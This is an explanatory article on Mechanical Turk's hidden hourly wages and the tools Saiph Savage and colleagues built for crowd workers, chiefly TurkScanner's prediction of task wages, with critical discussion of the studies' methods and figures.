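# TurkScanner and Saiph Savage's other tools for crowd workers

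## Mechanical Turk's hidden wages and the first tools for workers, 2005–2018

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online marketplace for small paid tasks, such as labeling an image or typing out a receipt. Between its opening in November 2005 and its closure on 30 September 2026, it supplied much of the labeled data behind AI systems. Workers saw what a task paid before they accepted it but not how long it would take, so they could not tell its hourly wage. *TurkScanner* (Saito, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) presented a machine-learning program to predict that wage. TurkScanner was one of several tools that the computer scientist Saiph Savage built with students and colleagues for workers on the site. Many of the others were browser plugins, small programs that can read and change the web pages a user visits.

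Savage studied computer engineering at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and earned a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Dr. Saiph Savage*. She worked at West Virginia University and UNAM before moving to Northeastern University, where she directs the Civic A.I. Lab. Susumu Saito of Waseda University in Tokyo is the first author of TurkScanner. Savage's other co-authors include Jeffrey Bigham of Carnegie Mellon University, Chun-Wei Chiang, who was also at West Virginia, and Benjamin Hanrahan of Pennsylvania State University. Savage told Millar, in *From Boston Mayor Wu's office to the global stage*, that she wants to design "interfaces that help workers to achieve their goals", which may differ from industry's.

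### How a worker chose a task

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk for its own staff. Vendors kept uploading duplicate entries for the same product, and Amazon's engineers could not detect them by computer, so the company set up a site where employees could flag them in spare moments. Silberman and Irani, in *Operating an employer reputation system*, trace the public marketplace to that site. Once it opened to outsiders, anyone could post small jobs as "Human Intelligence Tasks", or HITs, and set a price for each. Amazon called the people who posted them "requesters". Similar HITs posted together formed a HIT group, which might hold one task or a hundred thousand.

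Workers looking for tasks saw a list of HIT groups, ten to a page, each with a title, the requester's name and a reward. One group in Silberman and Irani's sample offered 136,725 tasks titled "Find images of these real estate agents" at four cents apiece. To make the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a worker had to finish each one in about 20 seconds. At two minutes each, they paid $1.20 an hour. The listing didn't show how long the tasks usually took, only the time allotted, a deadline that the requester could set far longer than the work needed. Workers could preview the first page of a task before accepting it, but that page was sometimes uninformative. If the task then took too long, they could "return" it without being paid.

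In a footnote to *Crowd-Workers* (2014), Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that Amazon's Mechanical Turk computed an effective hourly rate but showed it only to the requester who had posted the task.

Requesters also decided who could work and who got paid. They could screen workers by country, test results and approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters had accepted. Requesters had up to 30 days to approve or reject a submitted task. Rejected work was unpaid, but the requester could still keep and use it. The requester had to type some explanation, but a single full stop was enough, and Amazon's terms said it would not step into disputes. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which closed off later tasks. Workers had no official way to rate requesters. *Being A Turker* (Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues,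 2014) treats this as the clearest case of information asymmetry on the platform, where requesters knew much more about workers than workers knew about them.

Workers filled some of the gap by talking to each other. Martin and colleagues spent more than 200 hours reading Turker Nation, a forum whose largest section was a "hall of fame/shame" for requesters. Its members overwhelmingly treated Mechanical Turk as a job rather than a pastime, and compared notes on which requesters were worth working for. The highest yearly earnings anyone reported there were about $15,000, roughly what a full-time job at the federal minimum wage paid. But nobody knew how many hours that work had taken, so even the best-informed workers' figures did not show an hourly wage.

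### What the work paid

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) measured how long workers spent on tasks. Savage was one of its six authors, and the team presented it at a conference in April 2018. The data came from Callison-Burch's plugin, which workers had chosen to install, and covered 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. For each task, the plugin logged the reward and the times at which the worker accepted it and submitted or returned it. The study calculated each worker's hourly wage by dividing their total rewards by their total time on tasks, counting returned tasks as earning nothing. The median wage was $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 111 workers, about 4%, averaged more than $7.25.

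Accept-to-submit time is a crude measure of work. Many workers accepted several tasks at once, to stop others from taking them, and then did them one by one, so the same minute could count twice. The method also ignores the time between one task and the next. Hara and colleagues therefore recalculated the wage in two other ways. They first merged overlapping tasks into a single stretch of work, and then also joined stretches less than a minute apart, so that these short gaps counted as working time. Their estimates, in dollars per hour, were:

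| Method of counting time | Median worker | Mean worker | Median task or stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 1.77 | 3.13 | 2.54 |
| Overlapping tasks merged | 2.11 | 3.48 | 3.18 |
| Merged, with gaps under a minute included | 1.99 | 3.32 | 1.77 |

The paper's introduction gives the median hourly wage as $1.77 when unpaid work is counted and $3.18 when it is not, but the first figure is a median across workers and the second is a median across stretches of work. When both medians are calculated across workers, counting the short gaps between tasks lowers the wage by only about 12 cents an hour. This probably understates what workers lost by searching, because the calculation leaves out longer searches, such as a ten-minute hunt for the next task.

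Returned tasks mattered more, making up 12.8% of tasks but nearly a third of all logged hours, about 45,800 out of 144,000. Some of those hours may come from tabs that people left open, because the median returned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean over six minutes. Excluding all unpaid tasks, most of which were returned, raised the median hourly wage per task from $2.54 to $3.31. Only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the plugin captured were rejected, though it captured fewer than a third of outcomes. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may have returned doubtful tasks to protect their approval rates, in which case some of the pay lost on returned tasks was due to the risk of rejection.

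In the same data, the average requester paid $11.58 an hour. This figure is surprisingly high because it counts every requester once, however much work each one posted. If nine requesters each post one task at $12 an hour and a tenth posts a thousand tasks of the same length at $2 an hour, the average requester pays $11 an hour, but a worker who does all the tasks earns about $2.09. The real market was similarly lopsided. In the logs, 3,667 requesters had a single task and one had 405,709. The requester average also leaves out returned tasks, and a few very high payers pull it above the median of $4.57.

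About a quarter of the requesters with finished tasks on record, 4,473 in all, paid above the minimum wage, and workers had trouble telling which ones did. Tasks with higher rewards tended to pay more per hour, but in Hara and colleagues' regression the reward explained only 18% of the variation between HIT groups. Tasks that required special qualifications paid barely more than others, with a median of $2.63 an hour against $2.45. The type of work was a better guide, with medians of $1.13 an hour for transcribing images and $10.30 for evaluating videos. Workers had to learn such patterns by experience, and a later study of Savage's suggests that newcomers had not. In *The Expertise Involved in Deciding which HITs are Worth Doing*, Hanrahan, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that novices and experts judged good tasks alike but differed significantly over poor ones. They argue that this difference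 helped low-paying requesters to survive.

The $2 median is open to question because the sample was self-selected. Callison-Burch's pilot of the plugin, with 110 people, had found a median of $7.85 an hour. But 50 of those people were paid recruits, and up to 26 were undergraduates from a course on crowdsourcing. The pilot also tracked submitted tasks, whereas Hara and colleagues also counted the time workers lost on tasks they returned. The larger study is a much better guide, and its result falls within the range of $1 to $6 that earlier surveys of workers had suggested.

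### Ratings, timers and schedules

Turkopticon was the first of the well-known tools, and it dealt in opinions. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched it in January 2009, after asking workers to propose a bill of rights. Of the 67 who answered, 35 complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections and 26 wanted faster payment, as Irani and Silberman, in *Turkopticon*, report. The plugin put a button beside each requester's name in the task list. Hovering over it brought up average scores out of five for generosity, fairness, promptness and communication, with a link to written reviews. By January 2016 users had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. (The project later turned toward organizing workers.)

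In a 2014 experiment described by Silberman and Irani, economists found that requesters with good Turkopticon reputations paid effective wages about 40% higher than those with neutral or bad ones. But the scores were a weak guide to the hourly wage of a particular task, because they rated requesters, who might post many different tasks, and because "generosity" depended on who was judging. Irani and Silberman concede that $2 an hour could seem generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in the United States. In 2013 a Reddit user complained about reviewers who thought a dollar for an hour's work deserved five out of five. A redesigned review form, drafted in 2015, would have asked for the reward and the completion time instead.

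Callison-Burch's plugin, CrowdWorkers, timed each task from acceptance to submission, pooled the times of all its users, and combined them with the reward to give an average hourly rate. Workers could then sort the available tasks by that rate on a website. The task listing did not show this rate, which did not depend on anyone's judgment of what was generous. But a task had a rate only if someone had already done it with the plugin installed, and the timing had faults, such as counting coffee breaks as work. One user, reviewing the plugin on the Chrome Web Store in January 2019, found many hourly rates missing and many of the tasks already gone. This is a single complaint, but one would expect such problems from the design.

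*TurkBench*, by Hanrahan, Willamowski and colleagues, described a system designed to plan a worker's whole session. It scanned the market every few minutes, ranked the tasks by estimated pay and built each worker a schedule, so that nobody had to search between tasks. The worker set a session length, a minimum rate and a list of requesters to avoid. TurkBench estimated how long a task would take from the worker's own average on that task, or from the average of all its users if the worker had none. If nobody had done the task, it used the requester's time limit, which could make the pay estimate far too low. A 50-cent task that takes two minutes pays $15 an hour, but if the requester allows an hour for it, the estimate is 50 cents an hour.

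Hanrahan and colleagues acknowledged that they would underrate some tasks in this way. They had little evidence that the schedules helped, since they had shown the tool to only four workers, in half-hour demonstrations. The tool found a schedule projected to pay $6 an hour for one worker who typically made $2 to $3. The most experienced of the four said he would probably not use the schedules at all.

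TurkerView came from the workers' own forums. In *Introducing TurkerView.com*, its creator, ChrisTurk (2017), offered reviews that showed a requester's average hourly pay and completion times for individual tasks, which were much more concrete than a star rating. One review on TurkerView's *MTurk Answer Elicitation Ratings* page records 58 minutes spent writing video-game questions for $1.25, or $1.29 an hour, and the requester also rejected the work. These wages cover only time on the task. When TurkerView announced that its core users' average task wage had risen 30% over two years, it cautioned that the figure left out the time between tasks and that these workers were unusually efficient. ChrisTurk also acknowledged that the lookup returned nothing for a task if no one had submitted a time for it.

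CrowdWorkers, TurkBench and TurkerView all needed a worker to do a task before they could help others judge it. That first worker took the risk that the tools were meant to remove, and good tasks could vanish before a second worker could use the result. The records were also likely to be most plentiful for huge batches, which included much of the worst-paid work in Hara and colleagues' data, and sparsest for small requesters. The median requester in that study had six tasks on record. Turkopticon could help with a new task if its requester already had reviews, but it couldn't predict how long the task would take. Saito and colleagues pointed out that requesters posted new kinds of task all the time. Workers still had no sound estimate of the hourly wage for a task that nobody had timed.

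## How TurkScanner predicted a task's hourly wage, 2018–2020

TurkScanner predicted a task's hourly wage by dividing its reward by the predicted working time. Saito and colleagues timed workers on thousands of tasks, then trained a model to predict working time from a task's web page, the worker's background and the requester's reputation. In principle, the model could estimate a new task's wage before anyone had done the task. TurkScanner was a trained model, not a finished tool, and no worker used its predictions to choose tasks during the study.

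### Timing the work

In late October 2018 the team posted a short survey on Mechanical Turk. For 60 cents, workers answered questions about their age, income and experience, and installed a Google Chrome plugin. They then worked as usual for up to 10 days, earning a five-cent bonus for each task they timed. The 84 participants submitted 9,155 tasks from 1,641 HIT groups. Half of the participants did 34 tasks or fewer, and one did 1,958.

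The plugin timed each task in three ways because breaks and overlapping tasks had distorted earlier timings. When the worker submitted the task, a pop-up window showed the three results, and the worker chose the most accurate one or typed in a different time.

| Measure | Time counted | Main weakness | Share of tasks for which workers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME_ALL | From accepting the task to submitting it | Includes coffee breaks and other distractions | 50.0% |
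| TIME_FOCUS | Only while the task's tab was in front | Misses work in other tabs, such as surveys and web searches | 9.8% |
| TIME_BTN | Between the worker's clicks on a start-and-pause button | Fails if the worker forgets to click | 33.2% |
| TIME_CUSTOM | Whatever the worker typed in afterwards | Relies on the worker's own estimate | 7.0% |

Saito and colleagues had expected workers to choose the button most often. To remind them to use it, the plugin covered each new task with a black screen until they clicked, and put a red frame around the page while the timer ran. Workers started the timer on 92.5% of tasks but hardly ever paused it. When they chose the button's time, it was within ten seconds of TIME_ALL in 85.1% of cases. At least 78% of all final times were TIME_ALL or within ten seconds of it, so the more elaborate methods changed the result by more than ten seconds for about a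 fifth of tasks at most. The team could not tell whether workers rarely stopped in the middle of a task or forgot to pause the timer, because the plugin did not track what they were doing.

The percentages in the table come from the 7,608 records that remained after cleaning. The team removed 230 records from workers who used automated scripts and 213 with implausible times. They also dropped 1,104 records from the three largest HIT groups so that those groups wouldn't dominate the data. The remaining tasks, completed by 83 workers, took a median of 148 seconds and paid a median of $4.23 an hour. About 30% paid more than $7.25 an hour.

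These wages count only the time spent on submitted tasks, so they exclude returned tasks and unpaid work such as searching. They also exclude bonuses from requesters. Toxtli, Suri and Savage later set out to measure the unpaid work in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021). The closest earlier figure is the median of $3.31 an hour that Hara and colleagues found for paid tasks. The study's five-cent bonus may have affected which tasks people chose, since it adds $36 an hour on a five-second task.

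### From a web page to a wage

The model used 148 numbers, or "features", to describe each record. Of these, 71 described the task, including its reward, the number of words and links on its page, and whether any of 32 keywords, such as "survey" or "summarize", appeared. Another 28 described the worker, including age, experience, approval rate and installed plugins. The other 49 came from reviews of the requester on Turkopticon, its successor Turkopticon 2, and TurkerView, older tools with which TurkScanner also competed.

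Saito and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees to predict from these features how long a task would take. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the reward is above 20 cents or the page contains a video, and each path through it ends in a number. One small tree gives a crude estimate, so the training program builds another tree to correct the remaining errors and repeats this many times. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. A later version, described in Saito's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Fair-Trade Crowdsourcing*, used 350 to 450 trees, each at most three or four tests deep.

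The trees predicted the base-10 logarithm of the time a task would take. On this scale, 10 seconds becomes 1 and 100 seconds becomes 2, and predicting double the true time is an equally large error for a 20-second task and a 20-minute one. If the team had trained the model on plain seconds, a few very long tasks could have had a disproportionate effect on it.

To test the model, the team set aside a quarter of the workers, trained it on everyone else's tasks, and predicted how long the set-aside workers' tasks took. They rotated the groups until they had a prediction for every task, ran the whole procedure 50 times, and averaged the predictions for each task. No worker was in both the training and test data at once, so the predictions could not rely on data about how fast that person worked.

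The last step is to divide the task's pay by its predicted completion time. If a task pays 50 cents and the model predicts it will take 240 seconds, the predicted wage is $0.50 × 3,600 ÷ 240, or $7.50 an hour.

### How close the predictions came

Saito and colleagues sorted the predicted and actual times into 15 ranges, from 3–8 seconds up to more than 20 minutes. The prediction fell in the correct range for 17% of tasks, within one range of it for 47.4%, and within two for 70.8%. A prediction within two ranges can still be far off. If a 50-cent task takes 200 seconds, any prediction from 120 to 420 seconds is within two ranges, so the predicted wage could be anywhere from $4.29 to $15 an hour.

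The model overestimated how long short tasks would take and underestimated long ones. It never predicted less than 15 seconds, although 884 of the tasks took less. For tasks of 3 to 8 seconds, it usually predicted 30 to 45 seconds. A five-cent task that takes six seconds pays $30 an hour. If the model predicted 36 seconds, the task would seem to pay $5 an hour, and a worker who trusted the prediction would pass up a well-paid task.

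Errors on long tasks would do more harm, because they would lead workers to accept poorly paid tasks. The model predicted less than ten minutes for about half of the tasks that took more than 20, making their wages look at least twice as high as they were. Saito and colleagues suggest that training favored tasks of medium length, which were the most common, because it minimized the total error over all tasks.

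The TurkScanner paper's main result is that the tool predicted the hourly wage within a 75% error for 69.6% of tasks, and within 100% for 84.3%. The paper's introduction describes this as an error in working time, but its results section describes it as an error in the wage, which gives a different range. Suppose a 50-cent task takes 240 seconds and so pays $7.50 an hour. If the predicted time can be off by 75%, it ranges from 60 to 420 seconds, which puts the predicted wage between $30 and $4.29 an hour. If the predicted wage itself can be off by 75%, it ranges from $1.88 to $13.13 an hour.

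The 100% limit probably applies to the wage rather than the time, and the figures below assume this. The published breakdown by time range implies that about 1,300 predictions were more than double the true time. If the limit applied to time, all of them would have missed it, but only 1,196 tasks did.

With an allowed error of 75%, a task predicted to pay $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage, could really pay anywhere from $4.14 to $29. This makes the prediction a poor guide for a worker who wants to stay above the minimum wage, and 30% of predictions were off by more than 75%. The 100% limit is also a weak test, because a predicted wage can never be more than 100% too low. The 15.7% of tasks outside that limit must therefore all have been predicted to pay more than twice their real wage.

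Saito and colleagues did not report how often the predicted and actual wages fell on the same side of $7.25, which would have been more useful to workers. They also did not compare the model with a simple rule, such as guessing 148 seconds for every task, so it is hard to say how much the 148 features improved its predictions. The median predicted wage, $4.20, was close to the true median of $4.23, but medians can match even when individual predictions are far off.

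The model predicted wages reasonably well for tasks that paid up to about $15 an hour, but it often underestimated wages above that. When the team examined these tasks, they found that most were surveys hosted on other websites or pages that used JavaScript to add content as the worker went along. In both cases the plugin could read little of the work. A survey might appear as a few lines of instructions and a link, with no sign of how many questions it contained. According to Saito's dissertation, browsers' security rules often stopped the plugin from fetching the outside page. Underestimating these wages is a serious limitation, since workers would want such a tool to find well-paid tasks.

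### Tasks that nobody had done

The main advantage claimed for TurkScanner was that it could handle new tasks, and Saito and colleagues put "Previously Unseen Microtasks" in the title of a Japanese conference version. The 2019 test didn't establish this, because the team separated the data by worker, not by task, so tasks from the same HIT group could appear in both the training and the test data. If two workers had labeled images from the same batch, for example, the model could train on the first worker's times and then predict the second's for a task with the same reward, wording and requester. The test measured how well TurkScanner worked for new people, some of whom may have been doing tasks from HIT groups in the training data. Saito and colleagues do not say how many HIT groups appeared in both sets.

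The feature that appeared most often in the trees' tests, the number of tasks submitted in the same HIT group, adds to this doubt. The team suggests that it helps because workers are more likely to repeat short tasks. But for a task that nobody has done, it is zero whether the work takes ten seconds or ten minutes. The next three most-used features were the reward, the number of tasks left in the group and the number of words on the page, all of which are available for a new task.

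The TurkScanner chapter of Saito's dissertation keeps the split by worker and repeats the 2019 accuracy figures, even though it describes a smaller data set of 7,303 records and 101 features. The next chapter uses a stricter test, in which no HIT group appears in both the training and test data. That chapter also changes the definition of a correct prediction, so its results do not show how much accuracy the 2019 model would have lost on new tasks.

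The new definition came from asking workers which prediction errors they would accept. In *Predicting the Working Time of Microtasks Based on Workers' Perception*, Saito, Chiang and colleagues (2019) gathered 91,060 answers from 875 Mechanical Turk workers. Each question gave a predicted and an actual time for an imaginary task, and the worker judged whether the error was acceptable. When the task took longer than predicted, workers imagined that they had done it themselves. When it took less time, they imagined that they had turned it down and someone else had then done it. If they had imagined finishing early themselves, they might have welcomed it and accepted almost any error.

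For each predicted time, the team took the largest error that at least half the workers accepted, then fitted a curve to these limits. If the prediction is *p* seconds, the acceptable overrun in seconds is 164.3 × ln(*p* + 173.1) − 780.5, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives about 115 seconds for a one-minute prediction, 312 seconds for ten minutes and 573 seconds for an hour. The acceptable overrun was therefore nearly twice the predicted time for a one-minute task, but less than a sixth of it for an hour-long task. *MicroLapse*, a shorter paper based on the 60,760 answers about overruns, described the original TurkScanner method as "fairly successful for shorter microtasks".

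An error that workers accept can still cost them a lot. A 20-cent task with a predicted time of one minute seems to pay $12 an hour, but if it takes 175 seconds, which is within the limit workers accepted, it pays $4.11 an hour. The survey left out prices on purpose because Saito thought they would make the answers depend on each worker's wage goals. It therefore measured only how much error in the predicted time workers would tolerate, and they might have been stricter if they had seen how the errors affected their pay.

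Saito then trained three versions of the model, each with a different way of counting errors, and tested them on HIT groups absent from the training data. The percentages show how many predictions fell within workers' limits:

| Error counted in training | All tasks | Tasks up to 510 seconds | Tasks over 510 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In seconds | 65.3% | 69.9% | 35.2% |
| In the logarithm of seconds | 70.4% | 79.8% | 9.7% |
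| Relative to workers' tolerance | 73.6% | 79.1% | 31.0% |

The 73.6% figure is the best evidence that this approach can work on new tasks. Saito acknowledges that part of the improvement over the other versions was expected, because training and scoring used the same standard. The dissertation also does not mention separating workers between the training and test data, so the model may have trained on other records from the same people it was tested on.

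The logarithm, which the 2019 version used, did very badly on tasks longer than eight and a half minutes. Measuring errors by workers' tolerance helped a lot, but more than two-thirds of the predictions for long tasks, where a bad choice wastes the most time, were still unacceptable.

### From predictions to pay

The 2019 paper did not test whether seeing the predictions raised workers' pay. Saito and colleagues described a tool for them as the next step. Saito's February 2020 dissertation included a sample design that added a predicted time and wage to each task in the list, but Saito had yet to test it with users. Saito was also unsure whether to show the time, the wage or both, since $20 an hour doesn't mean much for a ten-second task.

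A platform could predict hourly wages from far more data than TurkScanner had. In *Prediction of Hourly Earnings and Completion Time on a Crowdsourcing Platform*, Lioznova, Bezzubtseva and colleagues (2020) used 18 million tasks done by 161,000 people. Their method improved predictions of hourly earnings by up to 25% over a simple method based only on users' past performance. A survey and an experiment with real users confirmed that people wanted to know their likely hourly earnings, and Yandex.Toloka put the earnings predictions into use. Saito and colleagues, by contrast, had to recruit workers and pay them for each record, although Amazon already calculated an hourly rate for requesters.

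Saito and colleagues also proposed a version for requesters, which would predict a task's hourly wage before it went online and suggest a higher reward if the wage was too low. Saito argues that some low pay is accidental, because requesters may time themselves on their own tasks, which they know too well, and finish faster than a worker would. To pay $7.25 an hour for a task predicted to take 240 seconds, a requester would have to offer 49 cents. If the task did take 240 seconds but the model had predicted 120, the suggested reward would be 25 cents, and workers would earn $3.75 an hour.

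Requesters can avoid this risk by measuring the time afterwards. In *Fair Work*, Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein (2019) offered requesters a line of code to add to a task's page. The system asked workers how long the task had taken, combined their answers, and paid a bonus if the reward fell short of the minimum wage. In tests, it estimated the right payment more accurately than requesters did, and workers' reported times were close to the observed ones. Fair Work needed no prediction, but it protected workers only on tasks whose requesters installed it.

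## Plugins tested with workers, 2018–2024

Besides TurkScanner, Savage and her colleagues tested other plugins with people doing paid tasks, in four studies published between 2018 and 2024. Two of the plugins, Crowd Coach and CultureFit, offered workers help on screen. The other two recorded what workers did, one to test a rule for choosing tasks that the researchers sent out by email.

### Tips from other workers

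Workers who got faster earned more per hour, but Mechanical Turk did little to help them improve. In earlier experiments, workers had written 800- to 1,000-character reviews of each other's work, and some spent 25% more time as a result. *Crowd Coach* (Chiang, Kasunic and Savage, 2018) tested advice of no more than 100 characters.

The plugin added a "provide tip" button to the Mechanical Turk page. Clicking it opened a small window where the worker chose one of eight task types, such as surveys or image tagging, and typed a tip. Other workers doing that type of task saw four tips at a time and could vote them up or down. Votes counted for more if they came from experienced workers whose votes tended to agree with everyone else's. The plugin showed the highest-rated tips first, mixed with new ones that needed votes.

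The field experiment involved 90 people who had done fewer than 100 tasks on Mechanical Turk and had performed similarly on a transcription test. They transcribed three recordings of about 28 seconds each, at 60 cents per recording, on a website that resembled Mechanical Turk. One group of 30 worked without tips, another saw random tips, and a third saw tips that other workers had rated highly. Seventy-seven people finished all three recordings. Those with the highly rated tips took an average of 184 seconds per recording, 30% less than the 263 seconds for those without tips. Random tips did not help; workers who saw them averaged 284 seconds.

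The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so there was no sign that the faster workers had become careless. But each group saw one fixed set of tips, so the result may depend largely on a few good ones. Chiang and colleagues report that the system helped "especially in audio transcription tasks", but transcription was the only kind of work they timed. They also didn't check whether workers stayed fast once the tips were gone.

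In a separate deployment, 179 workers were paid 40 cents to install the plugin and could use it on real tasks between 25 June and 7 July 2018. Ninety-six of them wrote 363 tips, including 139 about surveys and 60 about transcription, and 146 workers cast 1,401 votes. One popular tip recommended a browser extension that highlights chosen words in a survey. Another was "With Stanford surveys remember to read carefully." Of the 114 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 42% felt they had benefited greatly. Some wanted tips about the exact task they were doing, and others preferred general advice for beginners.

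Workers wrote and rated tips for about two weeks during the deployment, but they might not have continued. Chiang and colleagues point out that a worker who tells others how to please a good requester may lose that requester's tasks to them. The deployment did not measure speed, accuracy or pay.

### A rule copied from high earners

Most workers used transparency tools such as TurkerView and Turkopticon, yet most still earned less than the minimum wage. In *Becoming the Super Turker*, Savage, Chiang and colleagues (2020) argued that workers lacked guidance, because the tools displayed many scores and it was hard to know which mattered. Savage's team sought advice from "Super Turkers", workers who had done more than 10,000 tasks and earned above the minimum wage.

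One hundred Super Turkers took a survey, and the team kept the 68 who passed its attention checks. Each one arranged the steps they used to choose a task into a flowchart and gave the lowest scores they would accept. An algorithm searched the flowcharts for a short sequence of steps that many of them shared, and the team filled in the average minimum scores. This produced a three-step rule:

1. If TurkerView lists an hourly wage for the requester, work for them only if it is above $8.29.
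2. If it doesn't, check how fairly the requester approves and rejects work, and accept only a Turkopticon score above 3.69 out of 5.
3. If neither tool has the information, accept only tasks that pay more than 23 cents.

Most of the Super Turkers approved of the rule. The main objections came from those who specialized in large batches of small tasks. One warned that the rule could exclude an excellent batch of one-click tasks that paid five cents each.

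The team then recruited 100 novices, who had each done fewer than 500 tasks, for a 12-day experiment in late October 2018. For the first six days, everyone worked as usual while a plugin logged their tasks and earnings. The team then emailed the rule to half of them. These novices saw nothing new on their screens and had to check each task against the tools on their own. They received 50 cents for reading the rule and 10 cents for each task they completed by following it. The team excluded these payments when calculating their wages.

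Savage and colleagues calculated hourly wages from each day's income, including bonuses. They counted gaps of less than 12 minutes between tasks as working time, so the wages reflect much of the unpaid searching. In dollars per hour, the results were:

| Group | Workers analyzed | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the rule | 21 | 2.16 | 1.93 | 1.95 | 2.20 |
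| Did not receive it | 11 | 1.55 | 1.19 | 3.00 | 1.17 |

Wages did not change significantly for the novices who received the rule, but they fell for the comparison group, and the difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.006). Savage and colleagues suspect that tasks became scarcer in the second half of the study. The median search for a task that didn't meet the rule took 9 seconds in the first six days, but 121 seconds for the comparison group in the next six. If they are right, the rule may have kept novices' wages from falling when tasks were scarce, but it did not raise them above their earlier level.

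Even this is doubtful, because the analysis covers only 32 of the 100 novices. Fifty-one had uninstalled the plugin before the second half, including 32 of the 50 in the comparison group. The team then excluded seven comparison workers who were already choosing tasks that met the rule, and 12 people who had received the rule but never followed it. (These counts leave 19 people in the group with the rule, but the paper reports 21.) Savage and colleagues suggest that some of the 12 may have lacked the qualifications for tasks that met the rule. Excluding the 12 leaves out people for whom the advice may have been useless, and it undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable.

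The evidence that the rule identified well-paid tasks is better. Of the 9,503 tasks that novices submitted, 4,047 met the rule, and these paid a median of $7.04 an hour, compared with $3.27 for the rest. Those that met the rule took longer to find (a median of 61 seconds, compared with 9), but still paid more when search time was included, at $4.12 an hour compared with $2.13. Even when neither tool had data on the requester, tasks above 23 cents paid a median of $3.97 an hour and the others $2.76. But turning down a poorly paid task raises a worker's earnings only if a better one appears soon, and there may not have been enough well-paid tasks for everyone.

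The 2021 study by Hanrahan and colleagues suggests another reason the rule did not help novices more. The team showed screenshots of 50 real tasks to 47 novices and 30 experts, and asked them whether each task was fair and why. Experts discussed the hourly wage in 55 of their 150 answers, and novices in only 7. Experts also broke the task into steps in 71 answers, while novices did so in only one. One task offered eight cents for a survey of 55 questions. A novice gave it the top score for fairness because it was easy to understand, while an expert estimated that it could take half an hour and pay 16 cents an hour.

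The three-step rule had novices rely on other workers' ratings instead of teaching them to make this kind of estimate. Those ratings could be as generous as the novices' own. Workers on Turkopticon gave 4.56 out of 5 to a task that paid one cent for circling objects in a picture. The novices gave it 4.33, but the experts gave it 1.33. With no TurkerView wage to go by, someone following the rule could have accepted the task.

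The rule could also exclude good tasks. One task paid five cents for copying a web page's source code. A novice guessed that it would take a minute, or $3 an hour, but one of the researchers did it in about 15 seconds, or $12 an hour. The experts had thought the pay was fair, but if the task had no ratings, the 23-cent minimum would have excluded it. Participants judged the tasks without doing them, so most of their estimates were never checked.

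### Measuring unpaid work

Searching was only one of workers' unpaid activities. Toxtli and colleagues built their 2021 plugin to measure all of this "invisible labor." For a week, 100 Mechanical Turk workers, 45 of them in India and 41 in the United States, used it while completing 40,903 tasks. The plugin showed each worker a dashboard with graphs of how they had spent their time. There was no comparison group because the aim was to measure their work rather than change it.

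The plugin separated paid from unpaid work mainly by which Mechanical Turk page the worker was using. It counted time on a task as paid, and time on the search page, a requester's profile or the earnings page as unpaid. It counted time on the non-task pages only while the page was in front and the worker was typing, scrolling or using the mouse. It also recorded when workers returned a task or ran out of time on it, and classed both as unpaid work.

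The plugin checked each worker's task queue every 30 seconds to see which tasks they had accepted or finished. Tracking page visits alone was not enough, because some tasks took place on other websites and 96% of the workers sometimes had several tasks under way at once. The plugin timed the tasks themselves with methods adapted from TurkScanner.

Toxtli and colleagues deliberately undercounted unpaid work so that critics could not dismiss them as "exaggerated activists". They counted breaks and reading instructions as neither paid nor unpaid. To estimate reading time, the plugin measured the gap between accepting a task and first interacting with it. It also did not track searches outside Mechanical Turk, such as on workers' forums. But leaving out reading time shortens the working day, which makes hourly wages look higher both with and without unpaid work. The main categories were:

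| Category | Examples | Median minutes a day | Mean minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Checking earnings, working on tasks that timed out | 13 | 14 |
| Hypervigilance | Searching for tasks, watching requesters' profiles | 11 | 28 |
| Lack of guidance | Returning tasks after starting them, messaging requesters | 6 | 16 |
| General logistics | Logging in | 1 | 1 |

The paper names payments as the most time-consuming category, which is true by the median but not by the mean. Mean time spent on hypervigilance was twice that spent on payments, because some workers spent far more time on it than others. The workers who used requesters' profiles most opened several at once and went through them in turn, probably looking for new tasks. Most workers (92%) returned tasks, but only 37% had tasks time out. Those worst affected by timeouts tended to accept many tasks at once and then could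 not get to them all before the deadline.

Including unpaid work lowered the median hourly wage from $3.76 to $2.83. This drop of 93 cents is much larger than the 12 cents that Hara and colleagues found by counting only gaps of less than a minute.

The paper also reports that workers spent 33% of their time on unpaid work. This seems to be a share of paid and unpaid time combined, since the daily medians were 67 minutes paid and 33 minutes unpaid. In *Faculty research on AI and invisible labor honored for critical real-world impact*, Toxtli likewise told Millar that unpaid work was "one-third of all the labor" workers did on the platform.

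The drop in wages suggests that less than a third of workers' time was unpaid. If a third were unpaid, an hourly wage of $3.76 would fall to about $2.51. The fall to $2.83 implies unpaid time equal to 33% of *paid* time, or about a quarter of the total. Both figures could still be correct, because medians calculated separately may not be consistent with each other. For example, dividing the median daily earnings of $8.07 by the median 67 minutes of paid work gives $7.23 an hour, nearly double the paper's median wage. Alternatively, the team may have mistakenly applied the 33% to paid time when calculating the lower wage.

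Another inconsistency is harder to explain. Toxtli and colleagues also grouped workers by how they felt about the amount of unpaid work they did. In four of the five groups, which together contained 97% of the workers, the median measured time was between 56 minutes and 2 hours 23 minutes a day. The overall median of 33 minutes is hardly possible if these figures measure the same thing. The study shows that unpaid work substantially reduced hourly wages, but the exact share of workers' time it took up is uncertain.

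Workers who used tools spent 37% of their time on unpaid work, almost as much as the 39% spent by those without tools. The difference was much larger between workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, who spent 20%, and those without it, who spent 43%. The team suggests that Masters may have known better how to avoid unpaid work, but the study included only 21 of them.

### Notifications to suit different habits

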